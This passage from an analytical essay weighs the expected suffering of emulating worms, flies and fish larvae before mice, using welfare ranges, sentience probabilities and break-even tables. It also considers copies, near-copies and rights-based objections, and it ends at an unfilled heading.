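The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found came from the philosopher Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small pieces between the brains until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argued that you would never move to the other end of the table during the swap, yet you would be there once it was finished, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout. Which brain counts as "you" is a question about personal identity, and the answer doesn't settle how much experience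 there is.

Bostrom's ethical argument is the most persuasive one for emulations. Running a program a second time starts a second process, and if the first involved pain, it is hard to see how that would make the second painless. The argument isn't conclusive, because a defender of Unification could reject the intuition that copying a brain in pain adds more pain. But they would then have to accept that running the same painful program a billion times is no worse than running it once.

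Repeating part of a computation does not always create another mind. Bostrom imagines a computer in which every basic component has a duplicate, but the signals from each pair join before they reach the next component. He thinks this machine has only one stream of experience. A second stream requires a large part of the computer and its duplicate to run independently for long enough that a change in one would not affect the other. Two separate laptops meet this condition, but a computer that only performs each small calculation twice to catch errors does not.

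Someone unsure about Duplication should still give copies considerable weight. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 identical runs and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that each counts in full and a 90 per cent chance that together they count as one. The expected number of runs that count is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101.

### Diversity and near-copies

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) considers whether copies count by looking at good lives rather than painful ones. He imagines that researchers can give a terminally ill woman, Alice, another life as an emulation. They could run exactly the same life many times, or use the same resources to emulate many different people once each. He describes two possible objections to repeating Alice's life: *replication futility*, the view that further copies add no value, and *replication inferiority*, the view that they add some value but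 less than different lives would.

Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be less worthwhile than a billion different people. He doesn't think this is a case of ordinary diminishing returns. People enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first because they have had enough oranges, but Alice can't tire of lives she doesn't remember. He suggests that a diverse universe may be more interesting, and that giving one person so many lives may be unfair to everyone else.

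Neither reason applies well to suffering. A second identical torture may make the universe no more interesting, but that doesn't make it less bad. Making Alice endure every painful life herself would also seem unfair to her, which is a further objection rather than an excuse. Kent discusses another possibility that would apply equally to good and bad lives. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, there may be no fact that makes two identical runs two experiences. Bostrom rejects this view.

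Kent's emulations are exact copies that even use the same random numbers. Exact copies would be rare in a parameter sweep, because every run has different settings. Many models also add random noise, so even two runs with the same settings can differ. Exact copies are more likely when researchers check a published result, or when many people download and run the same demonstration.

Near-copies are much more common than exact copies. Kent imagines that one emulation briefly sees a slightly different shade of a colour. He argues that such a small difference could hardly affect the value of its life, so if an exact copy adds nothing, a near-copy can add very little. This would matter for a sweep, where thousands of runs may be nearly the same. For example, if each repetition counted half as much as the one before, a million similar runs would together count for less than two full runs.

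Applying this idea would require a way to measure similarity, and comparing settings may be the wrong way to do it. Prinz and colleagues chose one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 circuits that matched its rhythm to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, although the strengths of many synapses differed widely among them. If the circuits were conscious and their activity determined what they felt, they would be near-copies despite their different settings. Circuits with similar settings can also behave differently. Gonçalves and colleagues found that a circuit could keep its rhythm through large changes to its settings in some directions but lose it after a small change in others.

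The discount might also apply mostly to successful runs, because these all have to resemble the real animal, while failed runs can go wrong in many ways. If faulty models are the most likely to suffer, treating near-copies as one would reduce the suffering counted in a sweep by relatively little.

Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is very different from another's, and asks the same about cows, sheep, flatworms and amoebas. If near-copies count for less, a million emulated worms might count for much less than a million emulated mice, which would strengthen the case for starting with worms. But by the same reasoning, a farmer could mistreat thousands of animals in identical cages and claim that each additional one hardly mattered. This is a good reason not to discount similar suffering heavily.

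### Whether a one-second run can contain suffering

Many runs may be too short for some kinds of suffering. A person who touches a hot pan can feel pain within a second, but boredom or despair takes longer. Some of the animal states described earlier also take longer to develop, such as the sensitivity to heat that flies develop five days after losing a leg. A one-second run that began with a healthy fly could not reproduce that change.

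Modellers could save the state of a fly that has been injured for five days and start every run from there. The model would then have the effects of the injury from the first moment, and could be in pain at the start of each of a thousand one-second runs. We can therefore learn little about what a run contains from its length unless we also know how it starts.

Nobody knows the shortest time in which a brain can produce an experience. Bostrom says only that a separate stream would need to last "sufficiently long" relative to the computer's clock speed. If an experience took half a second to begin, the 0.2-second runs of Jaxley's large network would contain none, and a million one-second runs would contain at most half a million seconds of experience, or just under six days.

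Adding up short runs could also give a misleading total. A million one-second runs add up to about eleven and a half days. An animal in pain for that long might become exhausted or learn to dread what comes next, while the model would start afresh in each run. On the other hand, animals sometimes get used to a continuous stimulus, which a model that restarted every second would never do.

In the lobster sweep, the program ignored the first three seconds of every run to give the circuit time to recover from its artificial starting state. Those seconds made up as much as three-quarters of each run. Developers who did the same with an emulated animal would ignore its condition when its activity was likely to be most abnormal. They could reduce the problem by starting each run from a saved state that had already settled and stopping it as soon as they had their answer.

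### Spending the same computing on flies or mice

Small brains take less computing to emulate, so a laboratory can run more of them. If the computing needed for each simulated second is proportional to the number of neurons, the computing that runs one mouse can run about 500 flies.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing to simulate *C* neurons for one second. If the animal has *n* neurons, the laboratory can simulate it for *C*/*n* seconds. If the intensity of suffering is also proportional to the number of neurons, it equals *k* × *n*, where *k* is a constant. The expected suffering is then

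(*C*/*n*) × *p* × *q* × *d* × (*k* × *n*) = *C* × *k* × *p* × *q* × *d*

The number of neurons cancels out because each fly suffers 1/500 as intensely as a mouse, but there are 500 times as many flies. Choosing the smaller brain therefore makes no difference to the expected amount of suffering if flies and mice are equally likely to be sentient, the same is true of their emulations, and they spend the same share of their time suffering.

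The result changes if intensity grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The table compares 500 flies with one mouse under the scaling rules discussed earlier. The last column assumes that flies have a 30 per cent chance of being sentient and that mice are certainly sentient.

| How intensity grows with neurons | One fly's intensity (mouse = 1) | 500 flies, if certainly sentient | 500 flies, with a 30% chance |
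|---|---|---|---|
| With their square | 1/250,000 | 1/500 | 1/1,700 |
| In proportion | 1/500 | 1 | 0.3 |
| With the power 0.188 | 0.31 | 155 | 47 |
| With their logarithm | 0.66 | 330 | 100 |
| Not at all | 1 | 500 | 150 |

Under the last three rules, spending a given amount of computing on flies produces far more expected suffering than spending it on a mouse. If flies have a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, the two produce equal expected suffering when intensity grows with the number of neurons to the power of about 0.81. At lower powers, the flies are worse. Small brains are therefore the safer use of a fixed amount of computing only if intensity is at least fairly close to proportional to neuron count.

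Emulating a mouse probably takes more than 500 times as much computing as emulating a fly. If computing scaled with the number of synapses, and the whole mouse brain had as many per neuron as the mapped piece of cortex, one mouse would take as much computing as about 5,000 flies. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the main hardware limits on mammal-scale models are memory and the speed of communication between processors, while a whole insect-sized nervous system fits on one device. Both points suggest that more flies could be run in place of each mouse, which makes the flies' side of the comparison worse. More detailed fly models would have the opposite effect, because each one would need more computing.

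The calculation applies only if laboratories use all the computing they have. If a fly project stops once it has the runs it needs, using less computing per run does not add to the suffering. But a project is less likely to stop when extra runs take very little computing, as Deistler and colleagues' move from ten attempts to a thousand suggests. A cap on computing would therefore do little to limit suffering in a fly stage, since a cap that allowed one hour of mouse time would still allow at least 500 hours of fly time. A cap on the total simulated time for each species would address the problem directly.

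## Whether work on small brains prevents errors in mammals

Even a large number of fly emulation runs could be worthwhile if researchers learned from them how to avoid worse errors in mouse emulations. The evidence that they would is mostly plans and analogies, because nobody has finished emulating a small animal, let alone used the results to build a better mouse emulation.

### The detail-first strategy

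Zanichelli and colleagues call their plan for worms, fish larvae and flies "detail-first". Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, map the wiring and molecules of the same individual, and build the most detailed model they could. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time, such as gap junctions or neuropeptides, and check whether the model still matched the animal. If removing a detail made no difference, they could leave it out of a mouse model too.

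The plan starts with small animals because recording is much harder in larger brains. The largest recordings in mice follow about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. Mapping doesn't have the same limit, since technicians can take as long as they like over preserved tissue. Mouse modellers may therefore have a complete wiring map but few recordings of how each neuron behaves, so the plan depends on using small animals to learn a rule that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its connections and molecules.

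A good rule could greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose a mouse circuit has ten unmeasured quantities, each with five plausible values. Trying every combination would take 9,765,625 runs. If the rule narrowed each quantity to two values, trying them all would take 1,024 runs.

The plan's weakness is that modellers would rely most on the rule in cases where it is hardest to check. If the rule were slightly wrong about inhibitory neurons, it could cause errors in millions of simulated mouse cells at once. Spot checks would help, because physiologists have studied the electrical properties of mouse neurons quite thoroughly, especially in the cortex. But if researchers can test the rule on mouse neurons, they may also be able to learn much of it from them, without emulating a fly.

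### Solving the worm from the bottom up

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, propose a similar approach that concentrates on *C. elegans*. They compare neuroscience with electronics. Engineers can simulate a microchip from the known behaviour of its transistors, whereas neuroscientists usually observe an effect and then guess at its cause. Boyden and Körding want to measure the worm's parts and build upwards from them, at two levels:

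- **From molecules to neurons.** Researchers would use expansion microscopy to map the proteins in each neuron, work out how those proteins interact, and use the results to predict the neuron's electrical behaviour.
- **From neurons to the nervous system.** Researchers would activate one neuron with light, record how all the others respond, and repeat this for every neuron. Each measured response would become a component of the model.

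The builders would then test the model by changing it. For example, they could remove an ion channel from the model, use gene editing to remove the same channel from living worms, and compare the two. This test is more demanding than reproducing normal crawling, because they would not have fitted the model to worms without that channel.

Boyden and Körding hope to extend the method to fish larvae, mice and perhaps humans. They cite two principles found in simple animals that also held in mammals. Research on the sea slug *Aplysia* showed how enzymes called kinases regulate the strength of synapses, and research on the crab's stomach circuit showed how circuits keep their activity stable. But these principles are very general. A modeller who knows that kinases regulate synapses still has to search for the strength of any particular mouse synapse.

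### Which lessons are likely to carry over

The table is a judgement based on the evidence in this section, not a published ranking.

| Lesson from small animals | Likely to help with mice? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How to image and trace neurons | Mostly | Mouse neurons are larger and have more complex shapes |
| How to build and fit models | Mostly | Mouse models need far more memory and faster links between processors |
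| How to test a model | In outline | Many fly tests depend on neurons that researchers can identify in every fly |
| Which details to leave out | Partly | A detail may matter in one species but not in another |
| Which settings work | Rarely | Settings can fail even in another fly |

Better imaging and software would prevent some errors in mouse models, such as false connections and programming mistakes. But researchers can sometimes improve their software without emulating an animal, by testing it on an invented circuit whose correct settings they already know. Only lessons that require a working model of a whole animal are a reason to emulate flies first.

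Settings are the least likely to carry over. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) took the wiring of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing from four flies, and trained networks on each version to remember a direction. On their own wiring, the networks were wrong by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Moving the trained settings to another fly's wiring raised the typical error to between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as random guessing, which would give 90.

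The networks were also fragile. Making every connection 1 per cent stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Yad and Nabila then trained networks with added noise, which made them sturdier but less precise. After each move, they also readjusted about 30 numbers, one for each type of cell. When the two versions of the wiring came from the same fly and differed only in how software had filtered out weak connections, this mostly repaired the networks, and the typical error fell from 45 degrees to 8. When the wiring came from a different fly, the error fell only from 88 degrees to 57.

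This is one small circuit, and some of the fragility probably comes from the training method. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that settings tuned in flies would save mouse modellers much searching, because a mouse has no compass circuit with neurons that match the fly's, so the settings can't be transferred directly.

Lessons about which details to include are more promising. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. A mouse modeller who knew this would be less likely to rely on a wiring map alone.

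Lessons about what to omit are riskier. Insects appear to lack the opioid receptors through which mammals dampen pain, so a fly emulation could work without them. If modellers therefore left opioid signalling out of a mouse emulation too, the emulated mouse might walk and eat normally but lack this natural pain relief.

### How mammals differ

Most worm neurons don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of chemical they release varies with it. Most neurons in a mouse's brain send spikes, which are all or nothing. A rule that predicts the smooth response of a worm neuron may therefore be little help in predicting when a mouse neuron will fire. The worm also relies unusually heavily on chemicals that act outside synapses, so Randi's result may overstate how badly a wiring map would mislead someone modelling a mouse. Emulating flies and fish larvae is better practice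 in this respect, because many of their neurons spike.

Insects have many neurons that researchers can recognise in every individual. Every fly has an MN9 neuron, for example, so Shiu's team could stimulate taste neurons in their model and look for activity in MN9. Geneticists can also switch off a chosen type of neuron in living flies and see whether the flies' behaviour changes as the model predicted. Mouse researchers can target types of cell too, but a single neuron in one mouse's cortex generally has no exact counterpart in another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) covers comparisons between models and brains in general. Matching a model to brains cell by cell is likely to cause problems because the brains all differ somewhat, so the paper looks for more flexible ways of translating activity from one brain to another. Mouse modellers will need such methods,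 and they won't learn them by working with identified fly neurons.

Mammals also have a cortex, which flies and worms lack and fish have only in a very different form. If errors in cortical circuits can cause suffering, those errors will first appear in mouse emulations, whatever researchers have learned from earlier ones. Mice learn much more than flies, and experience changes the connections in their brains, so a modeller has to reproduce both the circuit a mouse was born with and what it has learned since. Shiu's fly model doesn't learn at all, so its success doesn't show how to do this.

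The fish larva avoids some of these problems because it has spiking neurons and the main divisions of a vertebrate brain. Lessons about the midbrain or hindbrain should therefore transfer better from fish than from flies. A researcher whose only aim is to prevent errors in mice has a reason, then, to put more effort into fish than into worms.

### The digital sphinx

Lessons from small animals could also be false. A team that judges its fly model by how well it walks may wrongly conclude that the model is right, and then use the same methods on a mouse. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and showed how easily this could happen.

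Their model of the worm has 302 neurons. The number of synapses in the connectome determines the strength of each connection, and the neuron's chemical determines whether it excites or inhibits. The body is a detailed physical simulation of a fly, with 42 motors for its six legs and 148 sensors that report the position and movement of its joints and body. The team connected the two as follows:

1. Signals from the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The team ignored what each neuron normally senses, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee.
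2. Activity spread through the worm's network, whose connections stayed fixed throughout.
3. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces in the fly's legs.

The team trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Here the score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real flies walking. After training, the sphinx walked very realistically, with the joint angles and leg coordination of a living fly.

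Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is "scientifically meaningless", since worms have no legs and wriggle to move. They say a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning takes place in the decoder. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version with random or shuffled wiring, which one of the journal's reviewers asked them to add. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. The activity in the worm network rose and fell with the fly's steps, but signals from the moving legs were driving it, so this doesn't show that the wiring produced a rhythm of its own.

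The study therefore shows that a model can walk like a fly with a worm's connectome, but not that the wiring contributed nothing or that every behaviour is as easy to imitate. A third reviewer suspected that navigating by sight would be harder to produce this way than a rhythmic movement like walking.

The reviewer also asked how researchers would recognise a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and didn't already know that something was wrong. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests replacing the connectome with a random network and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the behaviour is not evidence that the connectome is working as intended.

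This comparison can also mislead. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared how well models of the fly's learning centre remembered 60 smells with real and shuffled wiring. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher, whether Liu chose the other settings to suit it or gave each wiring its own settings. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with independent measurements of flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Liu takes this as a sign that the model is inadequate, not that a fly's wiring is bad for learning.

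Some of Liu's results held whatever settings were chosen, such as the finding that keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning. The method of comparing real with shuffled wiring should therefore be useful for mice, but only alongside mouse measurements that show which settings are realistic.

### The missing measurement

There is no known measured case in which work on small animals reduced the number of mammalian model runs. The number of mouse runs that a fly stage would prevent, *M* − *M′* in the break-even condition, is therefore a guess.

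The closest attempts to reuse what a model had learned were within one species. Researchers training a network to predict a zebrafish larva's brain activity first trained it on two other larvae, but this didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues warn against concluding much from one early failure, and better methods may succeed. But if researchers can't yet transfer what a network has learned from one fish to another, they have little basis for assuming that work on a fish will make a mouse's brain much easier to emulate.

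A direct test would be fairly simple. Two teams could fit models of the same piece of mouse cortex to the same recordings, one using a rule learned from flies or fish and the other starting from scratch. If both teams counted every run, including those they discarded, the difference between their totals would show how many runs the rule avoided for that circuit. The teams would also need to record what went wrong in each failed run, because some failures may involve much more suffering than others.

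### How much a faulty model suffers

Metzinger's warning about defective minds, quoted in Gizmodo, implies that errors in a conscious model are bad for it. He expects the first conscious machines to meet only the minimum conditions for having experiences and to suffer from functional and representational deficits. An emulated mouse that couldn't control its legs would have a functional deficit, and one that felt a touch on its tail as a touch on its nose would have a representational one.

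But having a deficit doesn't always mean suffering from it. A person born without a sense of smell may never be distressed by it, and some genetic defects prevent people from feeling pain. A defect causes suffering only if it produces a bad feeling or stops the animal from getting something it wants. Metzinger is still right to worry, because a random error in a brain model could easily do either. Chomanski adds that researchers may not know what sort of consciousness a system has, which would make it hard to tell a harmless defect from a terrible one.

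A badly broken model might instead feel nothing, as Sandberg suggested of an emulation having a seizure. Human seizures partly support this, because people usually lose awareness when a seizure involves both sides of the brain. But a seizure confined to one region can leave a person awake and intensely afraid. A model with one faulty region could be in a similar state, so the fact that it is having a seizure would be a poor reason to leave it running.

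If every defective model suffers, errors are safest in models of the animals least likely to be sentient, so researchers should stay with simple animals until they have learned to avoid as many kinds of error as possible. If badly broken models feel nothing, severe errors are harmless even in a model of a mouse, and the danger comes from models that almost work. Researchers could run fewer of these by testing single neurons and small circuits separately before connecting them into a whole brain.

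The difference matters because work on flies is likely to prevent severe errors more often than subtle ones. Software mistakes and false connections can silence a whole model or cause it to have a seizure, and the methods for avoiding them should carry over to mammals. Subtle errors are more likely to involve features specific to mammals, such as the cortex or opioid signalling. The figures below are hypothetical.

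| Type of error | Faulty mouse runs without fly work | Runs that fly work prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 600 |
| Subtle | 200 | 20 |

The fly work prevents 62 per cent of the suffering from faulty runs if all such runs involve equal suffering, but only 10 per cent if models with severe errors feel nothing. Suppose a fly run involves a thousandth of the expected suffering of a mouse run with a subtle error. The fly stage would then do more harm than good if it included more than 620,000 runs in the first case, or more than 20,000 in the second.

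Even the smaller benefit could disappear if fly work turned some crude models into conscious ones. If one in 30 of the 600 runs it kept from failing severely became a conscious model with a subtle error, that would add 20 such runs, as many as the fly work had removed.

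## Adding up expected suffering under different assumptions

Suppose one laboratory starts by emulating a mouse, while another emulates a worm, a fruit fly and a zebrafish larva first. By the break-even condition, the second plan involves less expected suffering only if its small-animal runs add less suffering than the mouse runs they prevent would have caused. Some of the numbers needed to check this have been published, but the most important ones are guesses.

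### The inputs

The calculation uses three sets of assumptions. In the *neuron case*, the intensity of an animal's suffering is proportional to its number of neurons. The *welfare-range case* uses published welfare ranges and gives flies a moderate chance of being sentient. The *near-zero case* gives worms and flies almost no weight but keeps the welfare-range assumptions for the fish larva.

| Input | Value | Sourced or assumed |
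|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Worm 300, fly 140,000, larva 100,000, mouse 70 million | Sourced: Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Chance of sentience, worm and fly | 6.8% and 45.1% | Sourced: Duffy |
| Chance of sentience, larva and mouse | 45.1% and 92.5% | Sourced for salmon and pigs; assumed to fit |
| Mean welfare ranges | Silkworm 0.018, soldier fly 0.044, salmon 0.136, pig 0.484 | Sourced; assumed to fit the worm, fly, larva and mouse |
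| Near-zero weights (mouse = 1) | Worm 1/1,000,000, fly 1/10,000 | Assumed |
| Runs in each small-animal stage | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Mouse runs without small-animal work | 20,000 | Assumed |
| Mouse runs prevented | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Length of a run, share of it spent suffering, chance that an emulation shares the animal's sentience | Same for every species | Assumed |

The sourced probabilities also rest largely on judgement. Duffy began with three researchers' estimates from 2019. She raised an estimate if the animal showed more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans do, and lowered it if the animal showed fewer. The estimates changed little, rising from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent for the fruit fly and falling from 7.8 to 6.8 per cent for *C. elegans*, partly because her formula deliberately dampens the effect of evidence by an amount she calls somewhat arbitrary. The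 worm's median is 0.4 per cent, far below the mean used here.

The fly's weight in the near-zero case combines a 1 per cent chance of sentience with feelings a hundredth as intense as a mouse's. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* finds no good argument for putting the chance of sentience below 1 per cent for any invertebrate it covers, or below 30 per cent for carp and salmon. It does not cover roundworms, so the worm's weight has no such support. The welfare-range case has a similar weakness, because its stand-in for the worm is a caterpillar with thousands of times as many neurons.

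The weight of a single run is the animal's expected suffering divided by the mouse's. In the neuron case, a fly has 1/500 of the mouse's intensity and about half the mouse's chance of sentience, so a fly run counts for about 1/1,000 of a mouse run. In the welfare-range case, the soldier fly figure is adjusted to the fruit fly's chance of sentience, and the silkworm figure is adjusted to the worm's.

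| One run (mouse = 1) | Neuron case | Welfare-range case | Near-zero case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1/3,200,000 | 0.03 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Fly | 1/1,000 | 0.14 | 1/10,000 |
| Fish larva | 1/1,400 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

### Straight to the mouse, or through three smaller animals

Multiplying these weights by 10,000 runs gives the suffering that each stage adds, measured in mouse runs. The total is also the number of mouse runs that the three stages must prevent to break even.

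| In mouse runs | Neuron case | Welfare-range case | Near-zero case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the worm | 0.003 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Added by the fly | 10 | 1,400 | 1 |
| Added by the fish larva | 7 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| **Must be prevented** | **17** | **4,500** | **2,800** |
| Total, straight to the mouse | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total, small animals first | 19,017 | 23,500 | 21,800 |

In the neuron case, the small-animal stages reduce total suffering even if they prevent only one in a thousand of the mouse runs. In the welfare-range case, they have to prevent more than a fifth. If they prevent only 1,000 runs, ascending order on balance adds as much suffering as 3,500 mouse runs.

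Even if invertebrates are given almost no weight, ascending order increases expected suffering, because the fish larva alone adds more than the small stages prevent. Without the fish, ascending order reduces expected suffering, provided that the worm and fly stages together prevent at least two mouse runs. Someone with these views should therefore support emulating worms and flies before mice, but be much more cautious about fish.

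### Which inputs reverse the answer

The next table varies the number of runs in each small-animal stage and shows how many mouse runs the three stages must prevent to offset the suffering they add. If the stages prevent 1,000 mouse runs, as assumed above, ascending order lowers expected suffering wherever the table's figure is below 1,000.

| Runs in each small stage | Neuron case | Welfare-range case | Near-zero case |
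|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 45 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 450 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 4,500 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 170 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 450,000 | 280,000 |

The answer changes once in every column. It changes between 1,000 and 10,000 runs in the welfare-range and near-zero cases, and between 100,000 and a million in the neuron case. Figures above 20,000 are impossible, because there would be only 20,000 mouse runs to prevent.

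Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the 15 results are:

- Multiplying or dividing the number of small-animal runs by ten can reverse 6 of them.
- Multiplying or dividing the number of mouse runs prevented by ten can reverse the same 6.
- Switching to one of the other two cases can also reverse 6.
- Moving the probabilities of sentience to the ends of the ranges suggested earlier (1–20 per cent for the worm, 10–60 for the fly and 7–60 for the larva) can reverse 3. The near-zero case keeps its fixed weights for the worm and fly.

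Two of these inputs could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Searches for the settings of a single neuron or small circuit have taken anywhere from nine to 18.5 million runs, and nobody has measured how many mouse runs small-animal work prevents. The ratio between these two inputs is therefore the most likely to reverse the answer. The next most likely is whether the intensity of suffering scales with neuron count, and the chance that flies are sentient matters less than either. Research on insect pain could greatly narrow the estimate of that chance without settling which plan is better. A laboratory that published all its runs, including the failures, would help settle that choice.

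### Testing each stage on its own

The three stages can pass as a group even if one of them does more harm than good.

**The worm stage** is easily justified in the neuron and near-zero cases, where preventing a single mouse run would make up for 10,000 worm runs many times over. In the welfare-range case, it has to prevent the equivalent of 300 mouse runs. Some of that reduction could come from the fly stage, and preventing about 2,100 fly runs would be enough. But most worm neurons don't spike, so lessons from the worm may not prevent that many runs.

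To offset the expected suffering it adds, emulating a fly first has to prevent 10 runs of a mouse emulation in the neuron case, 1,400 in the welfare-range case and one in the near-zero case. Better software and methods for testing models could plausibly prevent 10. Preventing 1,400 would probably require learning something about how neurons work that also holds in mammals.

**The fish larva** is the hardest of the three to judge. Its brain is the most like a mouse's, so what researchers learn from emulating it should transfer best, but in two of the three cases it also adds the most suffering. If its chance of sentience were 7 per cent instead of 45, the larva stage would have to prevent about 430 mouse runs instead of 2,800 to offset the suffering it adds.

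The order of the stages matters when a laboratory would learn some of the same things from each. Suppose, in the welfare-range case, that emulating either the fly or the fish alone would prevent 3,000 mouse runs, but emulating both would prevent only 4,000. The fly alone then reduces suffering by the equivalent of a net 1,600 mouse runs, and the fish alone by 200. Emulating both adds suffering equivalent to 4,200 mouse runs and prevents only 4,000, which is worse than emulating neither. A laboratory that has finished with flies should therefore ask what it would learn from fish that it had not already learned from flies.

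**A primate stage** between the mouse and the human would have to prevent many more human runs to reduce suffering, because primates and humans are so close in their capacity to suffer. Rethink Priorities has no estimate for monkeys, but its mean estimate of a pig's welfare range is about half a human's. If a macaque run involved half as much expected suffering as a human run, 10,000 macaque runs would have to prevent 5,000 human runs to offset their own suffering. Weighting suffering by neuron count lowers the requirement less than it does for flies. A macaque's brain would need about a tenth as much image storage as a human's, so if neuron count scales with brain volume, the macaque runs would still have to prevent about 1,000 human runs.

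This sum leaves out one advantage of the monkey stage. Many people think it is worse to create a damaged person than a damaged monkey, even if both suffer equally, and researchers may feel unable to delete a faulty human emulation. But monkeys, unlike people, can't consent to being copied. An emulated monkey's distress might also go unnoticed for longer, because it couldn't report that something was wrong, as a human emulation could if it were still able to speak. If suffering is all that counts, a long primate stage is hard to justify unless nearly every lesson from it carries over to humans.

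### Living animals used for recording and scanning

Emulation also uses living animals. Scanning takes few, since one animal can supply a whole map, but recording takes many more. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a fly model based on 459 pairs of courting flies, studies of up to 38 fish larvae, and two large mouse datasets from 115 and 81 animals. To make the first mouse dataset, scientists inserted probes 547 times into the brains of mice trained to turn a wheel. The worm network described earlier might eventually need 8,400 worms.

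The table converts the small animals into equivalent numbers of mice using the weights above, assuming each animal suffers for as long as a mouse would.

| Living animals | Neuron case | Welfare-range case | Near-zero case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 worms (projected) | 0.003 mice | 250 mice | 0.01 mice |
| 918 flies | 0.9 mice | 130 mice | 0.1 mice |
| 38 fish larvae | 0.03 mice | 11 mice | 11 mice |

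In the welfare-range case, the small animals count as much as about 390 mice, twice the 196 in the two mouse datasets. This figure probably overstates their suffering, because filming a worm or a courting fly is less invasive than putting probes into a mouse's brain. In the other two cases, the small animals count for much less than the mice.

A living mouse can suffer, whereas an emulation may feel nothing, so these figures could matter even though they look small beside thousands of runs. Suppose each mouse run lasts an hour, has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and would be in distress for half the time if it were. Preventing 1,000 such runs avoids 50 expected hours of distress. Just over two days of distress for one living mouse would cancel that benefit. If work on flies and fish changes the number of living mice researchers need by even a few, this could matter more than everything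 in the earlier tables.

### Living animals that emulations might spare

Mouse emulations might also replace some of the many experiments on live animals. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports 2,537,507 procedures on living animals that year, the fewest since the current law was passed in 1986. Mice, fish, rats and birds accounted for 95 per cent of them. About 81 per cent were mild or fell below the threshold for causing harm. *Still too many animals are suffering for science*, an article by the campaign group Naturewatch, counts 17,593 severe procedures. The Humane Research Trust reports 820,644 procedures on mice in 2024.

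If a mouse emulation replaced 1 per cent of those mouse procedures, it would spare about 8,200 a year in Great Britain alone. If emulating smaller animals first delayed it by five years, about 41,000 more procedures would take place. Even at only one hour of distress each, that would be roughly 800 times the 50 hours in the previous example. But if starting with smaller animals made the mouse emulation arrive sooner, that order would reduce suffering, because researchers who started with mice would spend longer on failed attempts and spare fewer animals.

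Replacing living animals with emulations also reduces suffering less than it appears to if the emulations might suffer. In IEET's summary of Sandberg's talk, a perfect emulation is "the ideal lab animal". But if an emulated mouse has a 10 per cent chance of feeling what a living one would, replacing one living mouse with more than ten runs of the same painful experiment increases expected suffering. Researchers might easily exceed that number if they could run an experiment a thousand times at little cost.

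A primate emulation could spare far fewer animals than a mouse emulation. Naturewatch reports that British laboratories used 1,845 non-human primates in 2025 that had not been used before, up from 1,478 the year before. Replacing all of them would affect fewer animals than replacing 1 per cent of mouse procedures, although each primate may suffer more than each mouse.

Official figures make it easier to count the harm avoided in mice than any harm added in flies. The Home Office's *Annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals, Great Britain 2024* (2025) omits worms and flies because the law on animal experiments doesn't cover them, so a project that moved its experiments from mice to flies would seem to have stopped experimenting on animals.

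### Whether a sum should decide

The analysis so far assumes that the plan with less expected suffering is better. Some people reject that assumption, and different reasons for rejecting it favour different orders of emulation.

#### Rights

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that many philosophers consider some kind of consciousness sufficient for moral rights. A right normally protects its holder from being sacrificed to benefit others. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though fewer people would die. If emulated flies have rights, a laboratory can't justify making them suffer on the grounds that this will spare mice.

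On this view, the small-animal stages are especially objectionable because their purpose is to have mistakes harm one group of animals for the benefit of another. Starting with mice avoids that wrong but still violates their rights, so a consistent defender of rights would probably oppose both plans. A theory that gives rights to mammals but not to insects favours emulating flies first, however many runs that takes.

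Rights theories have difficulty handling uncertainty. If a 5 per cent chance that a fly model has rights forbade everything that certainty would, nobody would be allowed to run any software that might conceivably be conscious. But if the strength of a right depends on how likely it is to exist, a rights theory has to weigh cases against one another, which makes it more like the expected suffering calculations it was meant to replace.

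#### Certain harms and worst cases

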